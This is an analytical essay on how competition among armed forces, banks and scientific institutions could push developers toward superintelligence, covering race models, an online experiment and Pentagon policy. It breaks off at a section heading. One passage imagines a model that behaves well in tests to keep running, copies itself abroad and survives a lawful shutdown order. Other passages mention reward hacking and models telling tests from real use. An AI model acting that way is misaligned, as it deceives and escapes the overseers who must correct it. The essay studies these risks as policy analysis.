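# Who will control the most powerful AI systems: competition among militaries, banks and scientific institutions as a driver of superintelligence

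## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable systems, and their customers include armed forces, banks and scientific institutions. These customers all have rivals, and a rival with better AI might win the battle, get the better price or publish first. Some researchers and writers on AI safety argue that the fear of falling behind is itself dangerous, because it leads customers to fund ever more capable systems and rush them into use, until people lose control of them.

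The strongest public models in December 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese and some months behind. Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading companies. Methods for making them behave as intended, and for noticing when they don't, are still imperfect.

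### Developers, AGI, superintelligence and alignment

A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Training is the expensive stage, in which the developer uses a great deal of computing power (compute, for short) to produce a working model from data. A bank that licenses a finished model and connects it to its own records is a customer, however advanced its use of the model.

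Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. There is no agreed way to measure it. OpenAI defines it in economic terms, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", a definition quoted by Anthony Aguirre of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares AI with a well-educated adult. It divides human intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities and measures them by adapting the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Those scores are now out of date, but the choice of measure still matters. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not directly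 predict automation, and a bank deciding whether to replace its analysts cares about how well AI does their work rather than whether it has a balanced range of mental abilities.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human performance in almost every intellectual field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Nobody has demonstrated such a system. A few researchers maintain that AGI already exists, but this is disputed.

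Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. This is hard even though the makers choose the training. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for good results, and as Rendall and colleagues explain, capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Training also doesn't reveal why a model behaves well, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour until circumstances change. Testing helps less than it used to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models had more often begun to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release.

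### Two meanings of "control"

When people ask who will control the most powerful AI, they usually mean who will have command, the legal and practical power of a person, company or state to decide what a system does. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of the company's models is about command. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a bargain that is also about command. The United States and China could agree now that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. The bargain makes sense only if there is a winner whose orders the superintelligence follows.

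Control of the system itself exists as long as some people, whoever they are, can still correct the system, restrain it or switch it off.

A state can have sole command of an AI system that nobody, including the state, controls. Suppose a government wins the race outright, takes over the country's leading developer, gives the defence ministry sole authority over the model, and puts soldiers around the data centres. No company, court or rival state can tell the ministry how to use the model. But training has left the model with a goal slightly different from the ministry's, and it behaves well in tests because good results keep it running. It copies itself onto computers abroad. When the minister lawfully orders a shutdown, the engineers switch off the data centre, but the copies keep running. Rendall and colleagues make the general point in terms of international relations, arguing that a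 state with a decisive lead might replace the anarchy of rival powers with a hierarchy under itself, but that a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch".

It remains uncertain how likely a superintelligence is to escape the control of those who command it. Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary* treats superhuman general AI as inherently uncontrollable, so that it would absorb power rather than grant it to anyone. The evidence does not support so strong a claim. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, accept that a superintelligence's goals may or may not conflict with human ones. The distinction between command and control requires only the weaker claim that someone could command a system without controlling it.

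"Loss of control" has no settled definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they disagree on basic points, such as whether the AI must be smarter than people and whether people could ever regain control. A bill in the US Senate would count any behaviour contrary to a system's instructions as loss of control, and ordinary chatbots behave that way fairly often. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

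The argument about competition ends with people unable to correct, restrain or switch off the AI systems that matter. This outcome is worse than a bounded event because nobody can contain it, but it need not kill anyone. It could also arrive slowly, as people hand over one decision after another. Stix and colleagues leave slow disempowerment out of their scheme because it is so uncertain. That is a fair choice for a manual on emergencies, but it omits one of the two main routes by which competition might lead to loss of control.

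### Where the idea comes from

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the term now covers any rapid growth in AI capability that comes from AI doing the research that improves AI. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition people often leave out when they quote him.

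In 1965 Good favoured building the machine and thought human survival depended on building it early. Someone had estimated that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good valued the machine at a million times as much, while noting that "the sign is uncertain". Good also expected that by about 1980 people and computers working closely together would perform feats impressive enough to attract large grants for further development.

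Good brought competition into his account later, as a reason for despair. In 1998 he wrote a biographical note for a computing award, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. The film-maker James Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant and describes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. By then Good suspected that the word "survival" in the first sentence of his paper should be "extinction", and thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The note is interesting as evidence that Good changed his mind, but he gave no further reasoning in it.

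The argument appears in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought a ban would fail even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, because advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

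Vinge applied the same reasoning to safety measures. He argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able than a machine without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous machine. He expected confinement to fail too, because a mind that thought a million times faster than the people holding it would have years of subjective time to devise helpful advice that would incidentally set it free.

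The claim about bans is the weaker of these. Vinge takes his examples of laws against thinking machines from fiction. He treats superintelligence as a prize like any other advance in automation, although he also says that such a machine would be nobody's tool. If governments came to believe that it would be nobody's tool, they would see the prize differently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes this objection with game theory. The key variable is how much harm a state thinks losing control would do. When a state expects enough harm, a moratorium can serve its own interest.

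### The five links

The argument, as applied to armies, banks and laboratories, has five steps. Each depends on conditions that might not hold.

1. Institutions fear falling behind. The fear does not have to be justified, because leaders act on what they believe, and "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as President Trump put it, is a belief. But it has to be a fear of lacking the most capable general models. An army that only wants better software for recognising vehicles in photographs pushes nobody towards superintelligence.

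2. Their demand pays developers. The sums have to be large enough to change what developers build, whether they arrive as revenue or as investment made in expectation of revenue. They also have to reward capability. A customer who pays for a cheap model, or a dependable one, is paying for something else.

3. Developers trade safety for speed. This requires a real trade-off, in which safety work uses up time, compute or performance that a rival could put to use. Formal race models work out how much risk a developer then accepts. It also requires that nobody punishes the developer who cuts corners, whether a regulator, a court or a customer. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such risk management was still voluntary, and a voluntary measure is the easiest kind to drop under pressure.

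4. Institutions deploy the systems widely and give them authority. Human checking has to be slow or expensive enough that an institution which keeps it loses to one which does not. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic incentives to use AI in high-stakes settings, including defence, and to give it wider permissions there. That is a forecast. Cost, old computer systems and plain institutional inertia all work against it.

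5. People lose control. Either the systems become able to resist correction, or institutions come to depend on them so heavily that nobody can afford to turn them off. Something also has to go wrong. Misalignment is the usual candidate, though Stix and colleagues point out that an ordinary malfunction could do it too, even if someone had solved alignment. And people have to miss the warning signs, or see them and fail to act. Experts disagree about whether they would catch a misaligned system in time.

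A chain of argument like this is weaker than it seems. If each of its five links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance. But the danger could also arise in other ways. Developers might cut corners to beat each other even if no army or bank were involved, and a careful developer might still build something it could not control. If a link failed, that would therefore weaken this explanation of the danger more than the case that the danger exists.

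### Buyers, not builders

Armies, banks and laboratories mostly buy frontier models and seldom train them, because training takes more compute and specialist staff than most customers could justify for their own use. Scientists used to have a more direct role. Keep the Future Human recounts that AI was largely an academic research problem until roughly 2020, but that large companies have since turned it into an engineering and product business, and researchers "are no longer in charge of the process".

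The pressure these institutions put on developers is largely indirect. A general who worries about China cannot order a company's engineers to skip a safety test, but can give the next contract to whichever company delivers sooner. A bank can change suppliers. Investors see the contracts, expect more of them, and fund the next round of training. The pressure to move faster can weaken or even reverse, since a bank's risk managers may well prefer last year's model, whose faults they know, to this month's.

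Governments can influence AI development more directly. They write the rules for developers and can fund development themselves. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Banks and universities can lobby for such a programme but cannot enact it.

It is also unclear how much these three kinds of customer matter compared with all the others. In Aguirre's account, the commercial prize is the world's total wage bill, because AGI could replace workers one for one. If developers and their investors mainly want that money, they would keep racing to sell to ordinary offices even if no military, bank or scientific institution bought from them.

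## How a race leads developers to accept more risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how far rival developers will trade safety for speed. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford issued the paper as a technical report, and a journal published it in 2016. Much of the later formal work on AI races extends or criticizes the model.

### A race between two teams

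In a simple model of the race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone. The losers' precautions don't affect this probability because the losers never finish their systems.

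A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system is safe, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is enmity, or how much worse a team rates a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as it is safe, while a team with e = 1 rates a rival's safe victory as badly as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

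Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower can let the leader win. That is worth (1 − e)s to the follower, because the leader's system works with probability s and the follower values a rival's success at 1 − e. Or the follower can undercut. To win, it has to go just below s − D, since it must make up the gap in capability, and winning at that safety level is worth almost s − D. Undercutting pays when

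s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

D/e is the highest safety level at which the follower does not try to undercut the leader. At any higher level, the teams undercut each other in turn until they reach D/e, and at any lower level the leader takes extra risk for no gain, since it wins anyway. The leader therefore settles at the smaller of 1 and D/e, the formula given by Armstrong and colleagues. For a lead of 0.2, the formula works out as follows.

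| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, if the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the follower could concede and expect 0.3, or drop to just under 0.4, win, and expect almost 0.4, so it would undercut. The leader would then lower its own level to just under 0.6 to get back in front, and the follower would cut again. The cuts would continue until the leader reached 0.4, because the follower then expects 0.2 whether it concedes or undercuts.

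The three rows differ only in how much the follower minds losing. The leader's technical advantage is the same in each, and both teams judge the danger correctly. The size of the lead matters just as much. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of only 0.05, the leader's safety falls to 0.1. In an exact tie, any enmity drives safety to zero. This last result is implausible for real developers. It arises because the higher score always wins in the model, so taking slightly more risk turns an even race into a certain victory.

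### More teams and more information

Real teams don't know in advance how large the gaps will be. To get an overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues let each team draw its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that ability matters a great deal and that skipping precautions gains little, which makes the race safer in every version of the model. They then compared three states of knowledge. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

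| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Under complete ignorance, this is because a team that cuts its precautions suffers the consequences only if it wins, which happens one time in two with two teams but only one time in five with five. The boost to its chance of winning from cutting precautions doesn't shrink in the same way. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Extra teams can then make the race slightly safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against a large field.

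Two economic models reach similar conclusions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. It finds that when the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that each laboratory has more reason to hurry when it has more competitors. If every extra laboratory also adds its own danger, each may slow down somewhat, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

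Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams can take more risk when they know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is almost level with a rival knows that a small cut in safety will decide the race, while a team that doesn't know where it stands has to consider all the cases in which it would have won or lost anyway. But full disclosure is sometimes safer in their model. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the chance of disaster is 42% if all capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own. They therefore suggested more sharing where enmity and μ are low and more secrecy where either is high, while noting that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

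Later work has further weakened the case for secrecy. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race, so a higher score makes winning more likely but not certain. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves the odds. A side whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 77% of the time when it is 6. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results converge on the original formula, D/e.

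Learning how close a rival is can make a side feel less pressure to cut corners if the gap is large, or more if it is small. In an example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity set at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above 6. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as private information, but anyone able to build such a technology probably has some idea of their own ability.

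Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as their historical example of the harm done by secrecy. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States sped up. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, while it had 40 itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer one such case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, which illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it.

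*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) challenges the idea that a close race is the most dangerous kind. In its model, two states gain knowledge by chance from one period to the next, and each always sees where the other stands. Each decides whether to deploy now or wait until it understands the technology better. A state that is behind will deploy at once, despite the risk, if it would hate to lose and has a decent chance of winning with what it already has. If that state catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the risk falls. If enmity is moderate, or the state that is behind has no real chance of winning, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. A leak of technical secrets could therefore raise or lower the risk.

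Newer models support openness more clearly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other do so. Such firms can sometimes hold each other to a safe pace without any government, because each knows that the other will respond if it speeds up. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. It then gains more by speeding up, so restraint is harder to sustain.

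Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once. No laboratory could then get ahead, so none would gain from hurrying, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan accepts that real publication falls well short of this, because it comes late, leaves things out and reaches foreign rivals.

Timing explains much of the disagreement. In the 2013 model, each team chooses one safety level for the whole race, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much safety it trades for speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can reward a rival's restraint when they see it. Frontier developers seem closer to the second case because they release new models repeatedly and watch one another's releases, although their internal models may be ahead of what the public can see. This suggests that hiding capabilities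 for the sake of safety is usually a mistake, but only theory supports that conclusion.

### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a simplified race. Every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone further won a prize worth £2, and the players split it if they tied.

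At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. In the 90% version, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45% chance of losing everything.

The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and neither held. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had expected safer play at 90%. A person's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, also failed to predict unsafe play. After seeing these results, the researchers added a version with a maximum risk of 10%, in which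 participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than in the other two. Participants apparently did respond to the level of risk, but not to the difference between 60% and 90%.

The researchers also reported that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind or when their rival had just chosen it.

These exploratory findings deserve less weight than a successful prediction would. Registering a hypothesis fixes in advance what counts as success. Once researchers have seen the data, they can examine many relationships in several ways, and if they test twenty unrelated quantities at the usual 5% threshold, they should expect about one to look significant by chance. A pattern found this way is a good reason to run another experiment, but it isn't a confirmed result.

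The link with the rival's last move is the more convincing of the two. After a rival's unsafe move, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on what else the analysis included. This pattern resembles the tit-for-tat play often seen in repeated games of cooperation. But in a separate analysis that allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

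The evidence about falling behind is thin, even though the paper takes its title from that finding. Players who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices mainly when both players had just chosen Safe. This result was barely significant in one of the two fullest versions of the main analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Simpler versions showed a weak association in the opposite direction.

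Every participant in the experiment also had a rival, so no reanalysis can show that competition made anyone less careful than they would have been alone. The setback affected only the winner, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster harms everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a rerun of the game with frontier language models. The models followed more extreme policies than people did, so the pattern in human play still needs a new test.

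### Where the assumptions matter

Assuming a single winner makes sense if the first superintelligence would give its holder a large enough lead to overpower all rivals. At present, frontier developers look more like firms sharing a market. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race has no end point, and each firm earns a continuous profit that rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A disaster would end both firms' profits.

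The firms still race after this change, but only under some conditions. If the danger from outrunning safety research is low, they race. If it is high, they cannot both keep racing forever, because each would do better to hold back. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what the firms expect of one another. Faster safety research and more patience about future profits both favour restraint.

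The original model also counts only the winner's precautions, so it understates the risk of a race in which several developers run dangerous systems before one of them wins. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the loser's precautions count as well, both sides took fewer of them. Each side bears all of the delay caused by its own caution, but its safety depends partly on the other side's precautions.

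The least realistic assumption is probably that each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit, since some safety work improves the product. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions reliably, so a developer gives up little by supplying one. A developer gives up much more by doing safety work that customers never see, such as checking a finished model for hidden goals while a rival is already selling.

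Gan models the trade-off between speed and safety more realistically. In the model, laboratories divide their compute between customers, capability research and safety research. Knowledge about safety builds up over time, so moving slowly makes the later, more dangerous systems safer. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from a published scenario. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on the share of compute going to capability research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Making every laboratory spend 25% of its compute on safety, instead of 5%, would cut it only to 54%.

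These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates. Gan assumed how fast the laboratories race, then calculated how much they would have to care about winning to choose that speed. The calculation is therefore not evidence of whether they care that much.

Better safety technology can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, where enmity is low, both states immediately deploy the most powerful version they have if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster, but hold back if the chance is above about 20%. Reducing the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall risk, because both states would start deploying. Further improvements reduce the risk once the technology is safe enough that everyone is deploying it anyway.

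The payoffs in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model also treat a disaster as equally bad for every team. Its value is set at 0, and its severity is reflected in enmity, which is in effect the loss from a rival's safe victory divided by the loss from a disaster. A team that thinks disaster would be ten times as bad as losing has an enmity of 0.1, and between two such teams a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gets a similar result for states considering a moratorium. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues the opposite, that a catastrophe which would strike both sides cancels out of their calculations and leaves only the fear of coming second. That holds only if the catastrophe is equally likely whatever a side does, and in the 2013 model cutting precautions makes it more likely.

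Teams may also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. In the two-team derivation above, the leader's safety level depends only on the follower's enmity. A leader that fears catastrophe must still cut its precautions to stay ahead if the follower thinks the danger is exaggerated. Convincing one developer of the risk may therefore achieve little unless the developer just behind it is also convinced.

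A race can be dangerous even when a disaster would harm only the state that deploys the technology. Stafford and colleagues modelled this case, and their main results held. As an example, they mention that more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, as the US military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the market is above a critical size, firms may race even when they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. Firms' calculations may also leave out the harm to anyone outside the race. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that a disaster would end, and they note that if firms also counted the losses to society, the range of conditions under which they always race would be narrower.

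## Militaries: why armed forces want the strongest models quickly

A state that loses a war can lose its territory, its government or its independence, so armed forces have more reason than banks or laboratories to fear a rival with better AI. The race models represent this fear as high enmity. It can arise even between states that only want to defend themselves. One state's defensive measures make others feel less safe, so they take similar measures, and the first state then faces better-armed neighbours. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

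### How one side's adoption leads to the other's

Imagine two hostile navies, neither of which plans to attack. To defend its coast, the first starts using AI to sort satellite images and radar tracks, so it can find and target an approaching ship in 20 minutes instead of two hours. The second hears about the system from speeches and contract notices, but can't tell from them how well it works.

Planes and missiles are easier to judge than AI because an enemy can count them. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted this way, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. The United States could correct its fears about Soviet missiles in 1961 by learning how many there were, but satellite photographs can't show how good a model is. The second navy's planners therefore assume that the system works, because overestimating it would waste money but underestimating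 it could lose them the fleet.

The second navy also has less time. Suppose its officers need 45 minutes to confirm a threat and approve a response. That was fast enough when the first navy needed two hours, but it is too slow now that the first navy needs only 20 minutes. The second navy can speed up the staff work with AI, drop some of the checks, or let a machine make some of the decisions. Any of these would make it react faster, and the first navy's 20 minutes may then no longer be fast enough.

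The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. General-purpose AI meets the second condition, since a model that finds flaws in software is equally useful for repairing them and for breaking in. Experts disagree about whether AI makes attacking easier than defending. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would undermine nuclear deterrence, but they also cite James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such attempts. Even if Fearon is right, a government that fears a first strike may attack early in a crisis.

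AI could also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues note that it might help monitor arms agreements and make leaders less prone to misjudge each other. They are more worried that two governments might each expect to win a war, perhaps because one doesn't know that the other has already broken into its computers. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that people will stay in charge of launch decisions. But the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating them, and a weaker state that was losing ground might be tempted to follow it.

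An army would want the strongest general models, and not just more AI, partly because capability is, again, hard to measure. A planner who cannot tell how good a rival's systems are can at least insist on having the newest available model.

### The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made speed official policy in a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders on 9 January that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He wrote that they had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

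Hegseth does not define "imperfect alignment". If he means it as AI researchers do, he is telling commanders to use systems that may not pursue the goals their users intend. But the sentence comes in a passage about deployment times and monthly reporting, so he may only mean offices that have not yet agreed on a plan. On either reading, his orders put speed first:

- The department must be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and this is to be "a primary procurement criterion".
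- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth's list of areas with "blockers" to remove includes testing, evaluation and certification.
- Officials will rank AI projects by speed and impact, and will decide future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps the mission.
- Officials will review the funding of any exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI.

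These orders also make programmes within the department compete with each other. A programme manager who wants another month of testing worries first about ranking below other programmes, and perhaps getting a smaller budget, and may never think about a foreign rival.

Hegseth's memorandum does not estimate either of the risks he compares. Its unclassified text never names China and describes the United States as already ahead. In the two-team race model, a large lead allows the leader to take precautions. Hegseth draws the opposite conclusion, that the United States should build on its lead by moving faster.

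There is a reasonable case for his plan to have small teams give soldiers systems, collect complaints within days and send out corrections. For a tool that mislabels trucks, this probably works better than spending five years on specifications. It works less well for faults that appear only in a crisis, or for a model that behaves well until circumstances change, because nobody complains until the damage has happened.

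Armed forces also need reliability, which should make them as cautious as a bank's risk managers about replacing a model whose faults they know. If a thorough test takes 90 days and developers release a better model every 60, an army that completes its tests will never use the newest model. The 30-day rule favours the newest model over thorough testing. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability or performance. That is a little unfair, since Hegseth also asks for measures of "mission impact", but he sets no comparable target for reliability.

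### How far adoption has gone

GenAI.mil is one of Hegseth's seven pace-setting projects. The platform, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, gives the department's staff access to commercial chatbots. Hegseth wants it to reach all three million military and civilian personnel, at every classification level. Much of that use will presumably be office work, such as drafting leave policies, and much like what other customers do with chatbots.

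The Maven Smart System, from the data company Palantir, puts satellite images and other intelligence on a single map and helps officers choose targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes an army corps that used the system in exercises. About 20 people did targeting work comparable to what had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises are easier than wars, so the real saving is probably smaller, but even a fraction of it would be hard for a rival army to ignore.

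American forces have since used AI in combat. Small Wars Journal (2026) relays a report that they used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir, in a raid on Caracas. Neither Anthropic nor the department would comment. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said in August that faster intelligence work with AI was allowing missions that would have been impossible years ago, according to Defense One (2026).

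The 2026 war with Iran was reportedly the first in which the US military used AI at scale to select targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes an investigation into a missile strike in that war, which hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that someone had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that computer systems had not shared data. Better-connected systems might have prevented the strike, and the Pentagon expects AI to help connect them, but a force that picks thousands of targets also has less time to read the notes on each one.

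The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, has used Anthropic's Mythos even though the Pentagon has excluded Anthropic from defence systems. This is the clearest example of demand driven by capability alone. Mythos is especially good at finding flaws in software. An agency that finds a flaw before its rivals do can repair or exploit it, and a slightly weaker model may not find it at all.

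Most of the department is adopting AI more slowly than Hegseth described in January. It needs a new four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to make it buy cheap drones. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that he announced the command on 30 September 2026 partly because the military's purchasing system was not keeping up with technology. According to a timetable obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the officials in charge want to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command operating by 1 October. The new command needs legislation, although the officials wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

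The command's purpose supports another objection, that much military AI is narrow and creates no demand for superintelligence. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone cost. A cheap drone needs software that can steer it and recognise a tank while running on a small chip and a battery. A better general model adds little to that, and the money goes mostly to drone makers.

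The objection holds for drones, but not for the whole strategy. At least three of the seven January projects depend on general models: GenAI.mil, a project to build AI agents for office work, and another to build agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Hegseth asks for the newest models and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. But a military with that policy will end up paying for superintelligence if developers build it, whether or not anyone in the military wanted it.

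### China's programmes

Chinese officials have expressed a similar fear of falling behind. *China's National Defense in the New Era*, a 2019 government white paper from the State Council Information Office, said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. It warned that China's military faced "technology surprise and growing technological generation gap" and still lagged far behind the world's leading forces. These warnings may have been partly meant to justify the defence budget, as is common in such documents everywhere, but they fit what outside scholars found in military writing.

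Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, studied that writing in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). She found that Chinese officers and strategists were following American AI projects closely. Some expected combat to become too fast for human thinking, which would force commanders to give machines a larger role. This is the same decision-time problem that the two navies have, described by strategists who believe their side is behind.

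Purchases are better evidence of what armed forces want than doctrine is. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, examined nearly 350 AI-related contracts from 2020. Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies were buying mostly narrow AI for intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in unmanned vehicles. The contracts cannot show how much the Chinese military now wants frontier models, because they predate the spread of large language models and public records leave out secret programmes.

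There is some evidence that the Chinese military uses general models that it did not pay to develop. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the military had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, into a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. An army that can download a model puts little money into the race to build the next one. China's best models are now open-weight too, which makes this approach even easier.

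Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American planners who assume otherwise are preparing for a race that their main rival has not fully joined. Chinese planners can read Hegseth's memorandum, which repeatedly refers to American "dominance", and may well decide that they have to join the race.

### The Chinese ship

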